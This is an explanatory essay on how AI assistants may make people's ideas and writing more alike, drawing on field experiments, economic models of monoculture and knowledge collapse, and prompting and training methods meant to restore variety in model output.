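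Individual papers that use AI can be more novel even if they cluster together. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI scored higher on measures of novelty and citations.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) is more relevant to assistants because it looks specifically at language models. It analysed 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. In medicine, language models at first widened the range of papers and later narrowed it. This is suggestive, but scientists often use these models to polish their writing, which could change the papers' embeddings and make them appear more similar even if what scientists study hasn't changed. The pandemic also changed the topics of medical research during the same period.

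### Product proposals at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a 2024 field experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. During a one-day online workshop, 791 employees developed proposals for real problems in their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. The employees had good reason to try hard, because the best proposals would go to the heads of their units. Because assignment was random, this experiment provides the cleanest comparison of work with and without AI among the field studies.

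Experts rated proposals by people working alone with AI 0.37 standard deviations higher than proposals by people working alone without it. Proposals by pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than those by people working alone without AI.

The experts also rated how technical each proposal was, from 1 to 7. Among people who worked alone without AI, research and development staff tended to propose technical solutions, while commercial staff proposed more market-oriented ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Each pair had one person from each group. Without AI, the pairs' proposals fell into two clusters, one technical and one commercial, perhaps because one partner usually dominated. With AI, they formed a single cluster in the middle.

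This may well be an improvement for the company, because a product has to be both feasible and marketable. It is also a loss of one kind of diversity, since a person's profession no longer predicts what they will propose. But the proposals as a whole may still be as varied as before. Two groups can have the same average because everyone proposes the same balanced product, or because both groups propose everything from the very technical to the very commercial.

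According to an endnote in the paper, the AI-assisted proposals had embeddings more similar to one another. This would favour the first possibility, but length could be distorting the result. People working alone wrote about 380 words without AI and nearly 890 with it, a much larger difference than in the petition study.

The paper's main argument against homogenization is that the gap between each employee's best and worst ideas was as large with AI as without it. But that gap measures variation in quality, and it could be just as large if every employee listed the same five ideas, ranging from poor to excellent.

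Many participants took more than three quarters of their final text from the assistant, word for word or nearly so, while others took none. The researchers had given everyone with AI a list of recommended prompts, which could have made their proposals more alike, but only 38 percent used the prompts.

### What this leaves open about alignment

Field data are useful mainly because they show how effects add up when some people use AI heavily, some edit its output and others don't use it at all. The petition study shows this for a whole website.

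It can't show whether assistant alignment is responsible, because everyone with access used the same tuned model. The Procter & Gamble experiment has the same limitation. The essay study compares the periods before and after ChatGPT's release, so it can't separate the effect of assistant training from the effect of millions of people starting to use a language model at all. ChatGPT was the first assistant that large numbers of people used, and most applicants and journalists had never tried GPT-3, a base model available since 2020.

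No field study found so far compares people who use a tuned model with people who use an untuned one. A website like Change.org could run such a test by randomly giving users drafts from models saved at different stages of training, such as those released with Olmo 3. A base model might write too many unusable drafts for a public website, but a model that has had only SFT could write usable ones. Comparing that model with its preference-tuned version would show how much preference tuning adds to the similarity of what people post.

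## When lost variety is an economic cost

If ten writers all produce better stories but the stories become more alike, it isn't obvious that anyone is worse off. Whether the lost variety is an economic cost depends on who needs it and whether the people who reduce it also bear the loss.

### From an externality to a social dilemma

An externality is an effect of someone's decision that falls on other people. A writer who takes an assistant's plot gets all the improvement in her own story. If the plot also makes stories as a whole less varied, most of the loss falls on other writers, whose stories compete with a more similar one, and on the readers who choose among them. In the University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity*, Hauser warned of a downward spiral, because better ratings give writers a reason to use AI even more.

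Suppose ten writers can each use an assistant that adds 2 points to the value of the user's own story but takes 0.3 points from each of the other nine stories. Each writer gains by using it whatever the others do, so all ten use it. Each then loses 2.7 points from the others' use and ends up 0.7 points worse off than if nobody had used it, which is a social dilemma. If each user took only 0.1 points from each of the other stories, every writer would come out 1.1 points ahead, so the group would be right to use the assistant even though the externality would still exist.

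A fall in variety creates a social dilemma only if someone values the variety of the whole set, such as a publisher looking for one outstanding manuscript or a reader who reads many stories. The loss must also fall mainly on people other than the user and be larger than the users' gains. If writers and readers just like the lighthouse plot better, the change is one of taste. A useful test is whether the writers would all agree to use the assistant less if everyone else did too.

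Many tasks fail this test because they need only one good answer. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, gives the example of teachers who generate homework problems. Two classes can get similar problems without harm, unless some teachers publish their solutions online, where other teachers' students can copy them.

The experiments on writing and brainstorming measured how similar people's work became, but not the economic cost of that similarity. We therefore have good evidence of convergence, but very little evidence about the size of the externality.

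### Searching for the single best idea

A company that asks its staff for product ideas may develop only one, so it cares about the quality of the best idea, which can fall even as the average rises.

Let each idea's quality have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between the qualities of any two ideas. If quality follows a normal distribution, we can write the quality of idea i as

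μ + σ × (√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ).

Z is luck that all the ideas share, and εᵢ is luck that belongs to idea i alone. Both are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Z moves every idea up or down together, so it doesn't help the company to pick one, and it averages zero over many searches. Only the separate luck helps, so the expected quality of the best of n ideas is

μ + σ × √(1 − ρ) × m_n,

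where m_n is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws.

For 100 ideas, m_n is about 2.51, so if the ideas are independent, the best one is on average 2.51σ better than a typical idea. Suppose an assistant improves the average idea by 0.3σ but gives the ideas' qualities a correlation of ρ. The gain disappears when 0.3 + 2.51 × √(1 − ρ) falls to 2.51, at a ρ of about 0.22.

| Number of ideas | m_n | Correlation that cancels a gain of 0.3σ |
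|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.18 |

Correlation therefore matters most to people who search widely. Someone who needs one idea and will use the first one they get should care only about the average.

These thresholds assume that the quality of one unaided person's idea is independent of the quality of another's. If the correlation were already 0.1, the assistant would have to raise it to about 0.31 to cancel the gain from 100 ideas.

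The calculation also assumes that the assistant leaves σ unchanged. With 100 independent ideas, a 12 percent fall in σ would cancel the gain too. The assistant may lower σ, because in Doshi and Hauser's experiment the weaker writers gained most and the strongest gained almost nothing. If that pattern is common, the best story in a set improves by less than the average story does.

Using cosine similarity to estimate ρ would be a mistake. Two lighthouse stories can have nearly the same plot but differ greatly in quality. Products as different as a smart kettlebell, a bicycle lock and a lunch box will all fail if they depend on an app that customers won't install.

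Within one set of ideas, a higher ρ shows up only as a smaller spread of quality, since the shared luck affects every idea equally. Researchers could look for it by comparing the spread of quality ratings with and without AI. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, the gap between each employee's best and worst ideas didn't shrink with AI. This is mild evidence against a large rise in ρ, but the experiment compared ideas from the same person, and ρ here is about ideas from different people.

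A company can also make up for correlation by generating more ideas. If ρ is 0.5 and the average gain is 0.3σ, the best of 100 assisted ideas is expected to be 2.07σ above the old average, compared with 2.51σ for the best of 100 ideas without AI. About 660 assisted ideas would close the gap, and an assistant can produce that many for very little money. The case for generating more ideas is strong where testing them is cheap. It is weaker where someone has to read all 660 and might miss the best one, or where the model keeps repeating the same few ideas, so that the 660 contain far fewer distinct ones.

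### Choosing from the same list

A shared tool can also reduce quality when people use it to choose among options. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the two evaluators make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list.

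If two firms hire with the same algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own human evaluator, it would get an independent opinion, which might pick out someone the algorithm underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in some cases each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would do better if both used human evaluators. The same could happen to two publishers that screen manuscripts with the same model.

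The proof depends on two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm that hires after another must do better when the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of ranking errors satisfy both conditions, but others, such as the Plackett–Luce model, don't. Under Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking makes no difference, so each firm should use the most accurate one available.

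The harm also requires the algorithm to be only somewhat better than people. If it is accurate enough, both firms gain from sharing it. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples, the losses are small. One is about 4 percent, and in another, with three firms, each firm's expected benefit falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove a limit on the loss for any number of firms and any number of sources of advice. When no firm can gain by switching its source, the total value of the candidates hired is at least half of what the best arrangement would achieve. To see why, take the candidates each firm would hire under the best arrangement:

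- If other firms have already hired candidates who make up at least half of that value, the actual total is at least half of the best one.
- Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available to firms that switch to the source they would use under the best arrangement. Since no firm can gain by switching, the firms must already be doing at least that well.

A loss of half would be large, although Kleinberg and colleagues call this result reassuring. The bound limits the worst case but isn't an estimate of the usual loss. It also assumes that no candidate has negative value and that each source is at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as incorrectly. An AI judge with a strong typicality bias could violate the second assumption by regularly ranking an excellent but unusual manuscript below an ordinary one. The guarantee weakens as such errors get worse, and disappears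 if there is no limit on them.

### When users of the same assistant compete

One optimistic reply to the worry about homogenization is that markets reward people for being different. If every studio makes a film about a lighthouse keeper, a studio that makes something else can win the rest of the audience. Raghavan uses a model of competition to examine how much this incentive limits homogenization.

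In the basic version, all producers use the same tool and ask for the same thing. The tool has a fixed order of possible outputs, from most to least likely. A producer can make the probabilities more or less even by changing the prompt or the temperature, but can't reverse their order. Each type of output has a value, and each producer gets less when others make the same type.

Suppose two producers each choose between a type worth 3 and a type worth 2, and split the value if they choose the same one. A producer without a rival would always make the first type, but if both did so, each would get 1.5. They do better by mixing, and the model has a stable point where each makes the first type 80 percent of the time. Neither can gain by changing the mix, because both types then yield the same average value (3 × (1 − 0.8/2) = 1.8 for the first and 2 × (1 − 0.2/2) = 1.8 for the second).

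But if the two producers have to use the same mix, their best choice is 60 percent of the first type and 40 percent of the second. This mix earns them a combined 3.8 on average, compared with 3.6 at the stable point and 3.0 if both always made the first type. Competition recovers most of the possible gain, but not all, because a producer who picks the more valuable type counts the full share it brings in, even though part of that share is taken from the rival.

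Raghavan proves that this pattern holds generally in the model. Variety increases with more competitors or a larger penalty for matching. The producers' choices are never more varied than would be best for the group, and the total value they create is at least half the maximum.

To test these predictions, Raghavan had six small language models play Scattergories, a game in which players name something in a category that starts with a given letter, such as a fish starting with S. Players who gave the same answer shared the point. The best temperature rose with the number of players, and the best model also changed. When playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92 percent of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68 percent, but Phi-3.5 did better against many opponents because it produced a wider range of valid answers.

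Raghavan suggests that Llama's more extensive post-training might explain its narrower range. If so, assistant alignment could make a model better for one user but worse for many competing users. The experiment can't establish this, because it included no base models and the two models differ in many other ways.

Competition may not solve the problem. In the reward trials with GPT-5 mini, rewarding originality reduced the loss of variety but didn't eliminate it, which fits the model. But producers in the model know how often their rivals make each type, while a real writer may not know that four other people have the same plot. Admissions essays appear to have converged even though applicants compete for places. A penalty for similarity also doesn't help people who write for an employer or a teacher who never sees the other texts.

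### Accepting the default to save effort

Variety can also fall when nobody competes and the assistant is perfectly representative. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) assumes that users know what they want, and that the assistant knows how tastes vary across the population but not what a particular user prefers. Without further information, the assistant produces the average. Users can spend effort explaining their preferences, or a fixed amount of effort doing the work themselves.

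People with common tastes accept the assistant's default output. Those with less common tastes explain only part of what they want, so the result is still closer to the average than they would like. People with very unusual tastes work without the assistant. If everyone uses the assistant, their outputs vary less than their preferences do, and the gap grows as communicating with the assistant gets harder.

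Castro and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the standard deviation of tastes and the cost of effort both equal 1. By their formulas, everyone within about 0.87 standard deviations of the average, or 61 percent of users, would accept the default. Work changes most for people at the edge of this group, whose tastes are somewhat unusual but not unusual enough to be worth explaining.

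This first stage involves homogenization but no social dilemma. Users knowingly give up some fidelity to save time, and they can always work alone. Nobody in the model cares what other people produce, so nobody is worse off.

Developers create an externality when they train the next assistant on these outputs. The new assistant reflects a narrower range of tastes, so people with unusual preferences must work harder to get what they want, and more of them accept outputs that suit them less well. Castro and colleagues call this a "death spiral". If everyone has to use the assistant and tastes have fixed limits, all outputs eventually become identical. Some variety always survives if people can work alone, because those with unusual tastes stop using the assistant and their work brings variety back into the training data. Easier communication with the assistant and carefully chosen human training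 data also help preserve variety.

Homogenization occurs in the model even without alignment. When the assistant underestimates how common unusual preferences are, people with those preferences bear almost all of the loss, while people with common tastes barely benefit because they would have accepted the default anyway. This suggests that people with unusual preferences would lose most if alignment made an assistant less representative. If everyone uses the assistant, training it to slightly over-represent unusual preferences can make the population better off overall.

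### When shared knowledge shrinks

The costs could grow over time if people stop finding things out for themselves. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) simulates 25 people who can learn from the full range of knowledge or, more cheaply, from an AI that leaves out the extremes. What they learn becomes public knowledge. They can see how valuable each source has been, so they have some reason to return to the full range when knowledge of the extremes becomes scarce.

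Peterson measures how far public knowledge is from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 if AI costs the same as other sources, 0.22 if it is 20 percent cheaper, and 0.40 if it is half the price. But the simulated AI is very narrow, omitting more than 40 percent of the true distribution. If it omits only what lies more than two standard deviations from the centre, the effect is minimal. Knowledge also stops narrowing after an initial loss unless each generation assumes that what the previous one knew is all there is to know. The simulation therefore shows how a collapse could happen, but its numbers shouldn't be read as forecasts.

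In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) focus on the effort people put into learning rather than on variety. They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, has to understand how bonds work and how much risk she can afford. Studying teaches her about both, and a little of what she learns adds to the general knowledge available to others. If an AI tells her what to buy, she studies less. Her own decision may improve, but she adds less to general knowledge.

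In the model, general knowledge eventually disappears if people cut back their effort sharply enough and the AI's advice is accurate enough. More accurate advice makes people better off up to a point, beyond which the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit of better advice. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help. The MIT Stone Center draws a drastic policy conclusion from the model, a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy.

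That policy relies too heavily on the model. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar don't measure how strongly people reduce their effort, although the collapse depends on it. It also criticizes the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge, which is hard to defend after AlphaFold's protein predictions. In an extension where AI does generate some knowledge, the collapse is only partial. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out differences in what people want and has no overlapping generations, so older people can't pass on what they know.

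People may also notice when an AI's advice is bad. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people can learn from an AI that learns from the population. In these simulations, easy copying brings the group no lasting benefit if people accept whatever they copy, but it brings one if they can reject a failed copy and learn for themselves.

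The externality remains despite these objections, even if total collapse is unlikely, because people who study less still leave less for others to learn from. But this loss of knowledge is different from the loss of variety in the story experiments, since a population could know less and still have varied ideas, or write stories with the same plot and know as much as before. The two losses are most closely linked when everybody uses the same system. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that replacing several specialized systems for pooling knowledge with a single global one makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject.

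## Ways to make a model's ideas more varied

Users and companies can get more varied ideas from a model by changing their prompts, and developers can do the same by changing how they train it. Both approaches can raise the measured variety of a model's output, sometimes to the level of a group of people. Researchers know much less about whether the extra ideas are good, especially when the variety comes from prompting.

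### Temperature

A temperature of T raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperatures above 1, unlikely words become more likely, whether they lead to an unusual idea or to nonsense.

Suppose only one next word makes sense. The model gives it a probability of 99.99 percent and spreads the other 0.01 percent evenly over 1,000 nonsensical words. At a temperature of 1.5, the chance of a nonsensical word rises to about 2 percent, and at 2 it rises to 24 percent. A short product description contains dozens of words, so very few descriptions written at a temperature of 2 would be free of nonsensical words.

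In experiments, raising the temperature made GPT-4o's ideas more varied, but still less varied than people's. Terwiesch and colleagues score the diversity of a set of ideas as 1 minus their average cosine similarity. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the diversity of GPT-4o's product ideas from 0.618 to 0.679, while students' ideas scored 0.773. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *Examining and Addressing Barriers to Diversity in LLM-Generated Ideas*, tested higher temperatures on ideas for fitness products. They counted the different combinations of the categories described earlier: fitness type, psychological need and product form. Among 990 ideas, GPT-4o covered 88 combinations at a temperature of 1 and 99 at 1.5, compared with 206 for people. At 2.0, its output was largely garbled. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that a higher temperature adds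 more incoherence than novelty.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of diversity collapse, also suggested a remedy that needs no training. In *verbalized sampling*, the user asks for several answers and the probability of each, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. A model asked for one joke typically gives a familiar one, but even a typical reply to a request for five has to contain five different jokes.

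Verbalized sampling asks a model for a list of answers and the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues found that it made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking directly did. Most of the benefit probably comes from asking for a list, and the stated probabilities may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 93 percent of the possible answers with the plain request and 78 percent with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92 and 89 percent.

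Asking a model for a long list of ideas can make them more varied. When Terwiesch and colleagues drew GPT-4o's product ideas at random from lists of 100, the diversity score was 0.679, compared with 0.452 when they started a new session for every idea. In a long list, the model can take account of what it has already proposed, but each new session tends to begin with the same few ideas.

Ten writers who each want a plot from a model would probably get more varied plots if each asked for a long list and picked from it at random, rather than asking for just one. The list wouldn't help if they all took the first item.

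### Why separate sessions repeat each other

Deng and colleagues investigated why separate sessions produce such similar ideas. They had 99 people and 99 GPT-4o sessions each propose ten fitness products, one at a time, with their earlier ideas in view.

Within a session, GPT-4o was no more repetitive than a person. Ten ideas from one person covered 8.4 combinations on average, and ten from one GPT-4o session covered 8.7. Deng and colleagues attribute the repetition in both cases to *fixation*, in which early ideas constrain later ones. Across sessions, however, GPT-4o's first ideas were less varied than those of different people. The first ideas of ten people covered 9.2 combinations, and those of ten GPT-4o sessions covered 5.9.

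Their explanation is that different people know different things. A surgeon who knits and a programmer who plays video games start from different places, whereas a language model blends what everyone has written and starts from roughly the same place each time.

Deng and colleagues gave each GPT-4o session a different person's first idea and asked for nine more, but those nine were no more varied across sessions than before. Terwiesch and colleagues raised diversity from 0.679 to 0.739 by asking GPT-4o for a different solution to the problem behind a student's idea. A person's idea may therefore increase variety more if the model has to work on the same problem than if it only sees the idea as an example.

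### Personas and revised titles

Deng and colleagues then tried a remedy for each cause. To imitate how knowledge is divided among people, they gave each session a persona prompt, such as a college student who enjoys Zumba or a retired politician who campaigned for library funding. They drew these "ordinary" personas at random from a public collection of about 200,000. To reduce fixation, they asked the model for ten short titles, told it to make them bolder and more different from one another, and only then asked for descriptions.

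The table shows the number of different combinations in 830 ideas from each group.

| Who produced the ideas, and how | Different combinations |
|---|---|
| People | 197 |
| People, short titles then revision | 193 |
| GPT-4o | 83 |
| GPT-4o, short titles then revision | 152 |
| GPT-4o with personas | 193 |
| GPT-4o with personas, short titles then revision | 248 |
| GPT-4o, full ideas one at a time then revision | 105 |
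| GPT-4o with personas, full ideas one at a time then revision | 203 |

Personas alone made GPT-4o's ideas almost as varied as people's. They made different sessions more distinct but slightly increased fixation within each session, presumably because the model kept returning to the persona's job or hobby. Short titles offset the added fixation, and with both methods GPT-4o produced 26 percent more combinations than people did.

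That lead depends heavily on the procedure. When GPT-4o wrote full ideas one at a time and then revised them, personas and revision together beat people by only 3 percent. Most of the extra gain therefore seems to come from drafting ten short titles together before working out any details, rather than from the instruction to revise.

Personas based on famous creative people produced less varied ideas than personas of ordinary people. In sets of 990 ideas, personas based on 99 fitness entrepreneurs, such as the founders of Peloton and Lululemon, produced 164 different combinations, compared with 210 for ordinary personas. Deng and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that such people often appear together in the training text and lead the model to similar ideas.

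Terwiesch and colleagues also raised GPT-4o's diversity score to 0.757 by using random personas. Random design constraints, such as a requirement that the product fold flat enough to fit in an envelope, raised it to 0.735. Random Shakespeare sonnets had almost no effect (0.686), so the added material apparently needs some connection to the task. Telling the model twice to make its ideas bolder lowered the score to 0.575, and many of the resulting products had a scent.

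But personas don't always help. Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier GPT-4 experiment on business ideas for reusing materials. Random personas made the ideas more alike in all four comparisons. In one, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.465 to 0.560, compared with 0.254 for the human ideas.

Deng and colleagues didn't test the quality of the ideas. In their measure, a useless product counts as much as a good one if both fill a new combination, and products inspired by a cryptographer's gaming blog may appeal to very few buyers. The result shows that GPT-4o can produce as wide a range of ideas as people can, but not that a company would find more products worth developing.

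### Simulated people who were less varied than real ones

Dong and Yakura reached nearly the opposite conclusion about personas. They created a persona for every participant in their metaphor experiment, based on the person's real background, including age, sex, ethnicity, education and first language. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b then used these personas to write metaphors for the same four experiences.

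Every pool of simulated metaphors was less diverse than every pool written by people, including the one by people who had received AI ideas. Claude's metaphors were the most diverse of the simulated ones, but they had only 75 percent of the diversity of those by unaided people. On Dong and Yakura's similarity measure, Claude's pool scored about 0.10 higher than the most uniform human pool, and GPT-4o mini's scored 0.24 higher.

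When GPT-4o mini simulated non-native speakers, writing in their languages and then translating the result, its similarity score fell from 0.698 to 0.606. Claude scored 0.528 with the same method, still above the 0.457 of the most uniform human pool. Raising the temperature also reduced similarity, but scores levelled off at around 0.50. Only GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2.0 scored lower, and about one in seven of its words was gibberish.

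The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

- **Personas.** Deng and colleagues chose personas at random from a collection full of unusual jobs and interests. Dong and Yakura described real participants mostly by demographic facts, so two people of similar age and education would get similar prompts. Their aim was to find out whether a model could stand in for particular people, whereas Deng and colleagues only needed prompts that led to different ideas.
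- **Task.** A persona's job or hobby can easily suggest a fitness product. It has less to do with what sitting through a boring class feels like.
- **Measure.** Dong and Yakura used embeddings, which probably favour people because they are sensitive to wording. Deng and colleagues counted categories.

The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation. Deng and colleagues also compared sessions with embeddings and found an average distance of 0.635 with ordinary personas, compared with 0.545 between people. Some of that distance may come from the wording of the persona rather than the idea. But Terwiesch and colleagues also used embeddings and found that random personas brought GPT-4o close to the human level.

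The personas and the task therefore seem more important. Testing Deng and colleagues' personas on the metaphor task, and demographic personas on fitness products, would show which of the two matters more. Until then, the safest reading is that varied enough personas can produce as much variety as people on product ideas. Describing a model's intended users by age and education isn't a reliable substitute for asking those users.

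### Newer models, mixed pools and longer lists

Terwiesch and colleagues report that newer models tend to produce more diverse product ideas. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 0.585. The three best later models, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0 and DeepSeek R1, scored between 0.752 and 0.756, close to the students' 0.773.

The trend is uneven, however. GPT-4o came out after GPT-4 Turbo but scored only 0.679. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored lowest, at 0.495, because an unusually large share of its ideas were about desk organizers. None of the models is more recent than February 2025, so the study doesn't show whether current assistants' ideas are as varied as people's.

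Mixing ideas from four companies' models gave a score of 0.763, which was not significantly different from the students' score. This was only slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo alone, but clearly better than the four models' average of about 0.736. Mixing models therefore mainly reduces the risk of relying on a single repetitive one.

The scores also imply that two ideas from different companies' models differed by about 0.77 on average, as much as two students' ideas did. This is much more encouraging than the results of the word tests and one-word questions, where competing models gave very similar answers. Terwiesch and colleagues probably found more variety because they drew ideas from long lists rather than using each model's first answer.

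A company can also ask the model for more ideas. For each of 200 student ideas, Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance to the closest GPT-4o idea. The average distance fell from 0.546 with 100 GPT-4o ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, and it was still falling. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell from 0.762 to 0.711.

Terwiesch and colleagues describe this as approaching human-level coverage, which seems optimistic. Generating ten times as many ideas reduced the average distance by only 12 percent, and the closest of 1,000 ideas typically had a cosine similarity of just 0.52 to the student's idea. More ideas are still worth having when they cost almost nothing, but someone has to sort through them.

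### Training a model to keep its variety

Prompting has to be repeated in every conversation. Developers can instead train the model to give more varied answers by default. The training methods differ in how they maintain quality as variety increases.

**Choosing different training pairs.** Lanchantin and colleagues' method, described in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), changes the pairs of answers used in preference tuning. It aims to make good answers more likely than bad ones, as usual, but also to make all the good answers about equally likely. The steps are:

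1. The model writes several answers to one request.
2. A reward model scores them, and the best and worst answers form two groups.
3. The method takes the most unusual answer from the good group and the least unusual from the bad group. One way to judge how unusual an answer is uses the probability that the model gives it.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the first answer to the second.

If several good stories feature a lighthouse keeper and one features a ghost ship, the ghost ship story becomes the preferred training example, even if its score is slightly lower. Lanchantin and colleagues report that choosing examples this way made stories about 75 percent more varied without a loss of quality.

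Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) later tested the method on three assistants in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, with less favourable results. The number of distinct answers did not change for one assistant and fell by 6 and 4 percent for the other two. This may be because the method can only choose among answers the model already gives. For example, if an assistant writes only lighthouse stories, the method can only pick the most unusual lighthouse story.

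Their method, ReDiPO, gets around this by also taking answers from the base model. The assistant rewrites these answers to improve them, and a filter removes any that are unsafe or don't follow the request. Training then uses preference pairs that favour answers adding variety. The number of distinct answers rose by 134 percent for Qwen3-4B, 33 percent for Olmo 3 7B and 44 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, with little loss on standard tests of quality. This is good evidence that base models contain usable ideas that their assistants rarely offer.

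**Paying separately for spread.** As described earlier, the KL penalty can be split into a part that rewards probable text and a part that rewards spread, both with weight β. Slocum and colleagues, in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the second part its own weight, written here as λ. The model then maximizes

E[r(x,y)] + β × E[log π_ref(y|x)] − λ × E[log π(y|x)],

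and the best possible model is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/λ) × exp(r(x,y)/λ).

Setting λ equal to β gives the standard solution. A typicality bias of strength α changes the power on the reference model's probabilities to (α + β)/λ, so a developer could cancel the bias by setting λ to α + β.

In the earlier example with four equally good plots, α was 0.5 and β was 0.1, and the chance that two users got the same plot rose from 30 to 72 percent. Setting λ to 0.6 would bring that chance back to 30 percent, but the larger λ makes the model less selective about quality. If one plot really were better by 0.5 points of reward, standard training without typicality bias would multiply its odds against another plot by 148. Training with λ at 0.6 would multiply them by only 2.3.

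Slocum and colleagues found that an intermediate λ worked best. At λ = 1, the model's answers would match the proportions in which people prefer them, apart from the reference model's influence. Some of the disagreement behind those proportions reflects real differences in taste, which are worth preserving, but some is error. In one widely used set of preference judgments, raters disagreed 37 percent of the time. A smaller λ works somewhat like a majority vote, removing some errors along with some minority tastes.

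λ acts like a temperature for whole answers. Raising the ordinary temperature makes every word choice more random, whereas this training can still make an answer unlikely if a nonsensical word would ruin it.

*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) makes variety the goal and requires only that the output meet a given level of quality.

**Rewarding quality and variety together.** *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes DARLING, a reinforcement learning method. The model writes several answers to the same request. Each answer gets a quality score and a diversity score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the answer differs from the others. The reward is the two scores multiplied together, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

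Suppose that a model writes three lighthouse stories, one ghost-ship story and one incoherent story:

| Story | Quality | Diversity | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse (each of three) | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| Ghost ship | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| Incoherent | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

Multiplying the two scores puts only the ghost ship above the average of 0.29 and leaves the incoherent story far below the rest. Adding them gives the incoherent story almost as much reward as a good lighthouse story. A sum also depends heavily on the scales of the two scores, so the model may learn to raise one and neglect the other.

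According to the DARLING paper, models trained for variety as well as quality did better on both than models trained for quality alone, in creative writing and competition mathematics. Rewarding variety may improve quality because the model tries more kinds of answer during training and finds some good ones it would otherwise have missed.

The methods above act during preference tuning or reinforcement learning, but most of the narrowing in Olmo 3 Think happened earlier, during SFT. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) offers an alternative to ordinary SFT that aims to keep the variety of the pretraining text. In the best cases, this method caused a sixth as much diversity collapse as ordinary SFT. Other methods aim to provide variety on demand. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with explicit markers for different kinds of answers, and *PRISM* (2026) trains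 models so that users can control how varied the samples are.

### Is prompting enough?

Jiang and colleagues found that a sampling method meant to increase variety barely helped, and they called for changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is little evidence of how well prompts would work, and that Jiang and colleagues didn't test any change to training either.

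One experiment tested five rewordings, fixed in advance, of a request for a metaphor, across 12 topics and 15 models. One version asked the model to consider which metaphor most language models would give and then choose something else. Another began, "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery". All five rewordings increased variety on most measures based on embeddings. With the poet prompt, the effective number of independent directions in the embeddings rose from 44 to 120. The poet prompt also produced the shortest answers, so answer length can't explain the increase.

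The evidence for more *ideas* is weaker. A language model labelled the core idea of each metaphor. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers the labeller could classify, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The share of answers that the labeller couldn't classify also rose, from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent. Those answers may contain original metaphors or be too obscure to express a clear idea. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't assess the answers' quality.

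Karouzos and colleagues argue that diversity collapse is determined during training and "cannot be addressed at inference time alone" (when people use the model). But they tested this by switching off a model's written reasoning, and didn't test the methods that Schaeffer and colleagues or Deng and colleagues tried, such as asking for unusual answers or giving the model personas.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate a model's default answers from what it can produce when asked, as Dierking and colleagues do. Karouzos and colleagues measured default answers, and a special prompt changes those only for the people who use it. Deng and colleagues showed that GPT-4o could give much more varied ideas than it does by default. Prompting should therefore work as long as the model can still be steered, and only training can help once it can't.

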